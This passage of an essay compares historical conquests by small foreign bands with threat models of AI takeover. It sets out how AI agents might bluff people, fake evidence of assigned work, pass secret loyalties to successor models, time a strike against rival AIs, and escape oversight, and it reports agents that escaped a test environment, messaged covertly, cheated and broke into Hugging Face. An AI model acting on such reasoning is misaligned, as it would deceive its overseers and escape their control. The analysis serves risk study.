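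Rulers could also gain acceptance by keeping existing offices and laws, and both Brooke and Guiscard kept many of them. They could also describe the same crown differently to different people. Roger II of Sicily owed his crown to a pope, but a Greek inscription translated by Peters-Custot calls him "king ruling thanks to the sceptre held by God" and does not mention the pope. Walker gave up the cover of a Nicaraguan president when he became president himself.

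### The stranger-king

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins developed the best-known theory of why people accept a foreign ruler. In *The Stranger-King* (1981), he observed that people in many societies, from Fiji to ancient Rome, believed their kings came from elsewhere. In one Fijian story, a shark carries a shipwrecked stranger ashore, and a local chief takes him in. The stranger marries the chief's daughter, and the ruling line descends from them.

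In Sahlins's account, the stranger first takes power through some violent or outrageous act, such as killing a relative. His power comes from being foreign, but the people then domesticate him and decide when he may hold it. When Fijians install a chief, he drinks kava, a ceremonial drink that stands for poison. He symbolically dies as an outsider and returns as a god of the local people.

In *On Kings* (2018), Graeber and Sahlins write that when an outsider becomes king, the descendants of the old native rulers often become his chief priests and advisers and control who succeeds him. They think scholars have overrated conquest as the origin of states, since people often have their own reasons for wanting a king from outside. They count Brooke and Cortés as late examples of such "stranger-kings".

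The theory partly fits Brooke, since the local rebels had wanted him as rajah. But his successors were a nephew from England and that nephew's son, not the children of a marriage to a chief's daughter. The part about marriage fits Guiscard better, although no Lombard council had the right to install him. The theory fits the Catalans badly, because they kept most Greeks out of both their families and their government.

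Sahlins wrote that his theory was about ideas that shape how people respond to events, not about what "actually happened". A Fijian story about a shark is therefore weak evidence that Fijians invited their first chief, though it may help explain how they treated later ones.

### Why choose an outsider as judge?

Henley's *Conflict, Justice, and the Stranger-King* (2004) gives a more practical explanation. He studied northern Sulawesi, an Indonesian region of small, feuding communities where the Dutch East India Company, and later the Dutch colonial state, gained authority with very few soldiers. In 1769 the Company had 47 people in the district of Minahasa, 36 of them soldiers. Local leaders regularly asked for Dutch outposts, and when the Company tried to withdraw one in 1795, angry chiefs detained the outpost's commander.

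Henley thinks people invited foreigners in because they wanted an impartial judge. Everyone in a small society had relatives and enemies there, so a local chief could hardly settle a feud without favouring someone, whereas a foreigner had no family ties to either side. By 1686 nearly all the minor kings and nobles of the Sangir islands, some 200 kilometres from Manado, were bringing their disputes to the Dutch commander there. Trade does not explain the invitations. In the early nineteenth century the Dutch government paid only about two-thirds of what private traders offered for gold and coffee, so producers smuggled.

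Outsiders could lose this advantage. Three times in the eighteenth century the Dutch gave judicial powers to particular Minahasan chiefs, who used them to help their own kin and set off local wars. According to an oral history recorded in the 1860s, a local woman had earlier persuaded the Spanish leader to make her son king of Minahasa, and the neighbouring people sought help from the Dutch.

Henley's and Sahlins's accounts are in some tension, because Sahlins's stranger becomes acceptable by marrying into the country, while Henley's has to stay equally aloof from everyone. Medieval Genoa required such aloofness by contract. It hired a foreign judge and administrator, the *podestà*, usually for a year, and forbade him to marry, buy property or even socialise with the Genoese. He brought enough soldiers to keep the peace between any two clans, but too few to defeat the whole city. A conqueror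 who wants to found a dynasty cannot easily remain so detached. Guiscard, for example, married into Salerno's ruling family and could then hardly pass for a neutral judge of its quarrels.

Henley and Caldwell (2008), in *Kings and Covenants*, add that a foreign king was easier to depose and provoked less envy. Many Sulawesi kings ruled under explicit contracts with the nobles. On the island of Buton, the installation ceremony included a cord for strangling a king who proved unsatisfactory, and in 1593 the nobles of Gowa exiled a king who had executed innocent people and frightened off foreign traders. Brooke saw such a system in 1840, the year before he became rajah, and noted that the king of Bone had the deciding voice only when his seven leading nobles disagreed.

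Henley thinks an outsider's reception depended on his strength and his impartiality. A weak outsider is of little use as an ally, and people fear a very strong one unless they trust him to be fair. Brooke and Walker both arrived as one side's hired help, but Brooke protected the defeated rebels, while Walker executed Corral and could no longer claim to judge between the parties.

### Whose account is it?

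Conquerors have good reason to say that people wanted them. A Dutch official who wrote in 1804 that the natives knew him to be impartial was praising himself, as Henley recognises when he calls the account "rather smug". Company officials also benefited from describing the country as violent, since that made their presence seem necessary. Local nobles who begged for a garrison may have wanted to use it against their rivals or their own subjects. Henley and Caldwell use the term "brutal realism" for the opposing view that stories about welcoming a foreign king merely dignify a conquest.

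Henley replies that both sides in a dispute often asked for Dutch judgement, and that similar reports come from Taiwan, the Philippines and New Guinea. The small garrisons are better evidence than the officials' opinions, because the Dutch could not have held the region with so few soldiers of their own. But they do not prove general consent. In 1661 only 65 Company soldiers, helped by many other Minahasans, forced 1,400 rebels in Minahasa to surrender. The Dutch clearly had local support, but the people of Tondano, who had rebelled, submitted because their neighbours had helped to defeat them.

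The same caution applies to the chiefs who vouched for Brooke while he employed them. The Malays who kept fighting for him after he lost Kuching in 1857 are more convincing evidence, because they could have been killed for supporting him then.

### Sforza and Walker

Sforza lasted without an investiture because the emperor could do little to protect or harm him. In the model, *q* was about the same as *p*, so the grant would have given him almost no protection. His neighbours' acceptance of him at the Peace of Lodi was worth far more, though a hereditary title might still have spared his heirs some bargaining with the towns.

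The United States was much stronger than any of Walker's enemies, but when it recognised his regime in May 1856, it did not promise to defend him. Costa Rica was already at war with him, and American recognition was unlikely to calm neighbours who feared American conquest. Patricio Rivas, who headed the recognised government, soon broke with Walker, and the regime lost most of what had made it look Nicaraguan.

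## The argument from small conquests to AI takeover

Walker, Brooke and the Normans all started much weaker than the countries they entered. An AI system acting against human wishes would probably start weak too, perhaps as a program in one laboratory with little money. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that, contrary to what some people think, such a system could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined.

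| Conqueror | Europeans | Opponent | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | about 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final siege | the Aztec empire, several million people | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final siege |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | the Inca empire, larger still | some Inca generals, a puppet emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | usually about 1,000 | port cities around the Indian Ocean | allies from local conflicts |

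Cortés and Pizarro each got a meeting with an emperor, took him hostage and gave orders through him. Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, wanted only the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take a huge region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place and serious quarrels in its own ranks. It needs an advantage over its opponents in technology and cunning, but not a large one. An AI might therefore do the same with better software for drones, military intelligence and persuasion. AIs might also advise one side in a war between two groups of people and end up as the real rulers.

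The size of the Spaniards' advantage is debatable. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. But the Aztecs had no steel or horses, and Kokotajlo later ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology. He also thought the small fleet Cortés built on the lake around the Aztec capital may have been necessary to win. If the Spaniards won because of things the Aztecs lacked altogether, the war is weaker evidence for what a modest advantage can do.

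### Winning one ally at a time

In a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler has to become a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning someone people obey because they expect everyone else to. Each victory brings him allies for the next fight, so he does not have to beat everyone at once.

This describes Mexico well. By the final siege, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army attacking the capital, and the two sides were similar in size. It also fits the Normans, who fought for one Lombard prince and then another before fighting for themselves.

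The model also shows how fragile such a rise can be. Suppose an army starts with 500 men and doubles with each success, so that it passes 100,000 after eight. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the army has a 43% chance of winning all eight. At 70%, that chance falls to about 6%, or one in seventeen. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in skill could produce a very large difference in results, and how a famous conqueror could have been one of many who tried.

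In the discussion after the talk, one participant asked why nobody had conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires have trouble with distance, language and loyalty. Another participant estimated that premodern empires rarely grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million before their empire split. An AI would have less trouble with distance and language, but it might still struggle to keep its human followers loyal.

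### The disease objection

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Kokotajlo credits, objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of European diseases. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing their emperor and his heir and setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It reached the Aztecs before Cortés's final assault. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was about pandemics, and that people should ask whether an AI could start one.

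Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease. He also argued that the two empires would still have been far stronger on paper after losing 90% of their strength, and that a conquest at odds of 1,000 to one is still remarkable, even if less so than one at 10,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses and nobody tends the crops. He also thought that Albuquerque's capture of some ports was too ordinary to be much evidence about AI.

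For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books. Before reading them, he had predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. He decided he had been right, and that the chance might even have been above 50%. Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for several months before smallpox arrived, and the revolt against him began after his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival.

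The exchange established that Cortés had captured the Mexican emperor and won his most important allies, the Tlaxcalans, before the epidemic, but not whether he could have retaken the capital without it. Kokotajlo's estimate is one reader's judgement, based mainly on a nineteenth-century narrative. Peru is a harder case for his argument, because there the disease had caused the civil war. He rightly points out that civil wars often happen without an epidemic, but an invader would still have to arrive during one.

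Barnett and Kokotajlo were also partly defending different claims. Both accepted that small groups have sometimes taken large areas, but Barnett denied that a small advantage in weapons or strategy is often enough by itself to do so.

The Normans in Italy, the Catalans in Greece and Brooke in Borneo took power without smallpox weakening their opponents, so they support Kokotajlo's view that a small group can win without it. But they are poor evidence that a group outnumbered 1,000 to one can conquer a region. At Civitate there was about one Norman horseman for every 330 southern Italians, and the Normans had already been fighting in the region for decades.

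A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions doubted that "conquest" was the right word. He argued that the Spaniards brought down two new and unpopular empires with local help, did much worse against the more fragmented Maya, and took a long time to control most people, and that the Portuguese were only one minor power among many in India. Kokotajlo replied that people have been conquered once they lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come decades later. This is a sensible standard for AI, but the moment is hard to recognise at the time. For example, Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements before his revolt failed.

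### Speaking for a distant king

Kokotajlo described the three conquests as "non-state entities conquering states, so to speak", because Spain and Portugal sent only a small part of their strength. The description fits Albuquerque poorly, since he was carrying out a plan he had helped the Portuguese king make and received more reinforcements than the other two conquerors.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo added that all three men had gained by claiming to speak for a powerful state that would soon send more soldiers. Sometimes this was a lie. Cortés was disobeying his superiors, and the next Spanish army came to arrest him. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* points out that the Aztecs did not know how many Spaniards might follow or what authority Cortés had, and they had no way to check. Killing him might have gained them time or brought on something worse.

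Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could bluff in a similar way. It could tell people that every later AI would give them the same advice, so they would have to get along with this one or do without AI. Unlike the Aztecs, people could test the claim by building or consulting other systems. But the claim might be true, particularly if developers trained those systems similarly.

If the conquistadors owed their success to the empires behind them, their victories are weak evidence about an AI with no empire. The Normans and the Catalans could not threaten anyone with a royal army, yet they won at Civitate and Halmyros. Their victories make a takeover without a sponsoring state look more plausible. Brooke is a less clear case, because his schooner looked like a warship and real warships later fought for him.

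Walker's experience suggests that a powerful patron can even be a liability, because neighbouring states feared that American conquest would follow him. But all these men could draw on recruits, lenders or merchants from home. That makes them weaker precedents for an AI, which would have no society of its own and would depend on human industry.

### The missing failures

When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo had little evidence. He thought that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that there had probably been failed attempts on India. Elsewhere he guessed that there were one or two failures for every success, compared with eleven in the rough tally of filibusters in the 1850s.

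The filibusters' record makes small conquests look much less likely to succeed, but it may understate the chance of an AI takeover. López and Crabb fought soldiers with guns much like their own, so their failures show how badly a small band does without a technical advantage. The AI systems that worry Kokotajlo would have one. A list of every armed Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the conquistadors' era, including those that met strong resistance and went home, would be better evidence.

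Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient cases. When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. The successful prediction is some evidence against the charge, but searching for another success could not show how many expeditions had failed.

This problem does not undermine his stated conclusion, which is only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". A few real cases are enough to show that, however many attempts failed, but they cannot show that an AI takeover is likely.

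### Why rivals might strike early

Cortés might have been safer if he had waited, since European power in the Americas was growing. But another Spaniard could then have conquered Mexico first. Groups of AIs with different aims might face the same choice. Each would gain strength by waiting, but a rival might meanwhile seize poorly defended data centres and other valuable resources.

Suppose a group has a chance *w*₀ of winning if it acts now and *w*₁ if it waits, and a rival has a chance *h* of acting first in the meantime. If it gets nothing when the rival acts first, it should act now when

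*w*₀ > (1 − *h*) × *w*₁.

If the group has a 20% chance of winning now and a 60% chance later, it should wait unless its rival is more than 67% likely to act first. If human allies raise its chance to 40% now but don't change its chance later, it should act once the rival is more than 33% likely to act first. Rivalry and human allies could therefore each lead AIs to attack before they were confident of winning.

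Humans might defeat the first takeover attempt by an AI in a weak position, as the Aztecs nearly defeated Cortés. But the AI's weakness could also make the attempt crueller. Cortés used terror to win over people he could not overpower, and the AI might do the same. It would also have reason to keep its promises to human allies if it wanted others to join.

The calculation leaves out bargaining. A rival AI might warn humans about the plot in return for better treatment, or two AIs might agree to share power. The calculation also treats a failed attack as no worse than losing the race, although an AI whose attack failed might be deleted, while one that came second might still have a role under the winner.

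### Recent uses of the analogy

Kokotajlo discussed the conquistadors again in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why a million copies of an AI should unite against humanity, when social classes so rarely unite against each other. Kokotajlo answered that the copies would be much more alike than any group of people. He added that they might not need to unite, since the Spaniards won even though Cortés had to break off his conquest to fight other Spaniards and Pizarro's men fought a civil war.

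The Catalan Company's history supports his argument, since its factions killed hundreds of their own comrades in 1307 and it still took Athens four years later. But infighting can also be fatal. Walker made an enemy of Vanderbilt, whose agent then helped Costa Rica cut off Walker's recruits. Cortés recruited the survivors of the army sent to arrest him, which was easier because they were fellow Spaniards who also wanted Aztec gold. AIs with different goals might have less reason to join the winner.

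*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup of 11 September 1973, in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende. The military took power very quickly, and the paper suggests that an AI could one day organise something similar by remote coordination. It adds that such a takeover would be harder to prevent if, like a secret human conspiracy, it gave few signs beforehand. A coup may be a better comparison than an invasion for AI systems that already work inside governments and companies. But Chile's generals already had soldiers who obeyed them, so the coup does not explain how an AI would get people to obey it. Sforza's career may be more useful here, because Milan gave him command of an army and he used the position to build his own power.

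*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* looks at these encounters from the weaker side. The Tlaxcalans gained the right to bear arms and exemptions from tribute by helping Cortés, but even in hindsight it is hard to say what the Aztecs should have done. The Māori fared badly under British colonisation, though less badly than Aboriginal Australians. The Māori had quickly adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders the British could negotiate with. The essay's advice to a weaker party is to study the newcomers, copy their technology, coordinate, and make clear that a fight would do the newcomers serious harm. Much of this would be harder against an AI that learned faster than people.

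### Divided countries and human conquerors

Nearly all the successful outsiders entered a country that was already divided. Many of the Aztecs' subjects hated them, the Incas had just fought a civil war, and Walker and Brooke joined civil conflicts. This only partly weakens the argument, because the world is always divided and an AI could choose its moment. But taking one country is easier than taking the world. The Normans never had to defeat every power in Europe, whereas Walker's neighbours united against him once he looked like a threat to them all. An AI trying to take over the world would give every government a reason to unite against it, though they would have to notice in time.

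The conquerors were also human. Guiscard married into Salerno's ruling family and left his duchy to the son of that marriage. An AI could not do this, and people might never accept it as one of their own. But the people of northern Sulawesi wanted Dutch judges because the Dutch had no relatives among them. An AI with a reputation for fairness might win obedience in the same way, at least until people suspected that it had interests of its own.

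## What AI agents would lack without human society

Walker, Brooke and the Normans could at least draw on the society they came from, but AI agents acting on their own would come from the society they were trying to take over. The people who made their chips and ran their power stations would also try to switch them off if they noticed what was happening. Francesco Sforza was in a slightly similar position, since Milan was paying him when he began to build his own state, but he could also feed his army from Pavia.

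| What a ruler needs | Mercenary bands | AI agents | Better or worse placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements | recruits from home, local fighters, sons | more copies of the same model | better, while there are chips to run them |
| Income | wages, plunder, taxes | earned or stolen money and computing power | better at earning, worse at holding property |
| Local partners | chiefs, officials, allied soldiers | people who supply electricity, chips and repairs | worse, because they need so many |
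| Recognition | popes, kings, other governments | a person or company acting for them | worse |
| Succession | sons, nephews, councils | stored copies and later models | better, unless the developer locks the model away |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents they were. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but there was no sign that they had tampered with public models. Hugging Face removed them and rebuilt the affected machines. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

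The agents were taking a very hard test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, and were looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work and pooled computing power from different test runs. They ran mainly on OpenAI's resources but also ran programs on Hugging Face's servers. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. It also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

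OpenAI was unknowingly sponsoring the agents, and their venture ended soon after it found out. This is weak evidence about how agents trying to survive would fare, because these were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI also took a long time to find out. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

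Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of and into computer systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Earlier that year, the evaluation organisation METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to remove. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

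Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks a few rogue AIs may already exist, but he does not expect them to be "terribly long-lived without substantial human intervention", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*. He expects many more within a few years but doubts that they will have much power to coerce anyone. The article disagrees and argues that rogue agents could take over the software that runs banks, air traffic control or the electric grid. They could do damage that way, but agents that shut down the grid might also cut off their own electricity.

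### Copies instead of recruits

An AI system with access to more chips can almost immediately start another copy of itself with all its skills, whereas a Norman count who lost a knight had to train another or wait for one to arrive from France.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous through numbers alone. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that developed the first AI able to do anything a person can do from a computer could also run many copies of it. On the estimates he used, the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more machines, or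 found ways to run on fewer chips, there could soon be billions.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against people. The July incident gives mixed evidence on that. Agents with different tasks cooperated without anyone telling them to, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own. But others refused to join in, a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, and some got in each other's way.

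Copies also share weaknesses. If a developer finds a reliable way to detect or block one copy, it will probably work on the rest. By contrast, the Byzantines still had well over a thousand Catalan soldiers to deal with after the Alans killed Roger de Flor in 1305. A copy needs a chip to run, so the number of active copies depends on who controls the machines.

### Money and a safe place to run

AI agents could steal computing power, rent it or earn the money to buy it. Karnofsky imagines AI copies earning as much as well-paid engineers, scientists and financial traders. The Catalans at Gallipoli ruined the farms that fed them. The AIs would have a better source of income, because customers who found their work useful would have a reason to keep paying for it.

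Keeping the money would be harder. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them in return for money or a promise of better treatment after the takeover, or because the AIs had threatened them. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. If the AIs eventually acquired serious weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

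The Normans had a headquarters of this kind at Aversa, with farmland that could support them between wars. A data centre would be much easier to besiege, because it needs constant electricity and new chips every few years.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. According to a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, the AI would then probably doom itself as well, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems use, last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves a few specialised firms at each step, in different parts of the world, and much of what their engineers know is not written down.

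If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would fail within three years. That is slower than Walker's losses in Nicaragua, but the power grid would fail much sooner than the chips.

The post also answers some objections:

- The AI might work out how to run everything itself, but it would be gambling its future on skills it had never tested.
- It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.
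- It could force or persuade the necessary workers to help, but there are a great many of them, in many countries.
- It might not care whether it survived. But without long-term goals, it would also have less reason to seize power in the first place.

The reply about practice is probably the weakest. Companies would like AI to run chip factories and power stations because it could save them money, so the AI could practise openly, on its owners' instructions. A commenter on the post also objected that it overlooks partial solutions that a resourceful AI would find. For example, a small population of AIs might run for years on solar panels and chips from abandoned data centres while it rebuilt the rest, if its robots could repair one another.

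Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that extinction scenarios treat the physical world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the planner. Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills humanity in 2030. The objection is stronger against the 2030 date than against the order of events, since the AI in the scenario builds its factories before it kills anyone.

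Karnofsky and AI Impacts could both be right. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. AIs might be able to enslave or contain people years before they could survive killing them all.

### How soon could AI do without people?

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for forecasters, meaning an AI population with enough machinery to keep copying itself indefinitely after every human has died. It would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and build the robots to maintain them. The AIs would need to control this equipment already, not just be able to run it. Cotra thought this could happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

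In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee explain why they disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, sees less than a 10% chance of this happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or their software. Lee points out that robots can dance but have trouble picking something up without crushing it, because they lack the many touch sensors and precise movement of human hands. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem and that a much better AI could do a lot with existing bodies, but she would like to know whether anyone could build a very good hand for $100 million. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with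 poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra points to an advance in general-purpose robotics at Google DeepMind, which released videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. She expects the technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it didn't improve, she would expect robots to take longer to replace people. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

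Lee worries at least as much about repair. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars and need mending after a few days. If a million robots each went back to the factory once a week, it would have to do 52 million repairs a year, but if they lasted ten years, it would have to replace only 100,000 a year. Lee learned to be cautious after he saw a company's delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later they were not, even though they had needed no major breakthrough.

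The timeline also depends heavily on how many robots are needed. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, and none wore out, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robots, which fits her ten-year forecast. Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind, and expects production to reach that total ten to twenty years after a working prototype, which does not yet exist.

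Unwritten knowledge might cause further delays. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because the demand for chips makes it profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that the first reply works better for chip factories than for the thousands of other products they depend on. For those products, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots.

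Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could plausibly fall to a few thousand, who would do the tasks that millions of robots don't. Lee thinks the number would stay much higher, because the last 1% of the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task, that person has to be in Chile.

Lee seems more convincing about how slowly people build and maintain physical things. The main reason to doubt his forecast is that past robot companies lacked AI engineers better than their human ones. Cotra expects AI to speed up the engineering, and thinks it might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves like bacteria. Nobody has built such machines, so it is hard to say how much that possibility should shorten the forecast.

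### Ruling people it still needs

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly gain firm control of the world before they were self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work for them.

All five regimes depended on the people they ruled. The Brookes relied on Malay officials and Iban war parties who greatly outnumbered the Europeans in Sarawak. This gave subjects some bargaining power. Bisignano, for example, kept its fortifications when it agreed to pay Guiscard tribute. But subjects rarely all refused to cooperate at once, so their bargaining power did not free them. Workers in power stations could similarly switch off an AI government, but only if they knew who they were working for and enough of them acted together.

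An AI could supervise its subjects much more closely than a rajah could. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people would not put up with it. He estimates that the AI would need tens of millions of people. Cotra is more worried about a later stage, when AIs need only thousands or hundreds, because coercing or recruiting a small group would then be enough.

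People would lose their bargaining power as robots took over their work. The Muslims and Greeks of Norman Sicily were in a similar position once Latin settlers outnumbered them. But the kings of Sicily, like Olson's stationary bandit, always needed somebody to tax. A self-sufficient AI population would not have this reason to spare people, though it might have others.

### A human ruler with AI soldiers

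AI agents have no legal standing, so they could hardly ask other governments to recognise them as rulers. They could instead work through a person who has that standing. The AI headquarters Karnofsky describes would officially belong to a human, much as Walker's early decrees carried President Rivas's signature. Walker lost that cover when Rivas broke with him, and a human front for AI agents could also change sides.

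A person could also use AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this might happen. A head of state might insist that military robots put presidential orders first. The head of an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems and plan a coup. Afterwards the new ruler could use AI to break strikes and replace the allies who had helped.

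A president or general who used AI to seize power would start with the recognition and chain of command that Walker lacked, and would have AI followers that did not desert. The argument assumes AI better than top human experts and, for the most extreme outcomes, robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. If Lee is right about robots, a usurper will need human workers for decades. But a coup requires far fewer robots than a self-sufficient economy does. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and most people might keep going to work. An AI-enabled coup could therefore happen long before AI could operate without human workers.

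Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Italian states hired several captains at once for much the same reason. The Ambrosian Republic did so and distrusted Sforza from the start, but still lost Milan to him. An AI system whose loyalty nobody doubted would be harder to guard against.

### Continuity without heirs

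Facino Cane had no heir to take over his hold on Milan, but an AI system doesn't need one, because anyone with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can start it again years later. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely, and so perhaps stay in power for good.

Groups of agents can also outlast their individual members. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal system and accidentally deleted the messages its agents had been leaving for one another. OpenAI reports that within days, agents in new test runs had set up another way to communicate. But they could do this only because OpenAI had restarted the tests. The agents had no control over whether the company would run their model again, and OpenAI locked the model away after the break-in.

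Models also go out of date quickly, so agents with lasting aims would have to pass those aims on to more capable successors. Forethought describes how AI systems that do a company's research could pass on a secret loyalty by training the next generation to share it, and that generation could do the same. A condottiere had much less control over what his sons would want. Inspectors would get a new chance to discover the loyalty each time the company trained a model, but Forethought warns that this might be very difficult if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.
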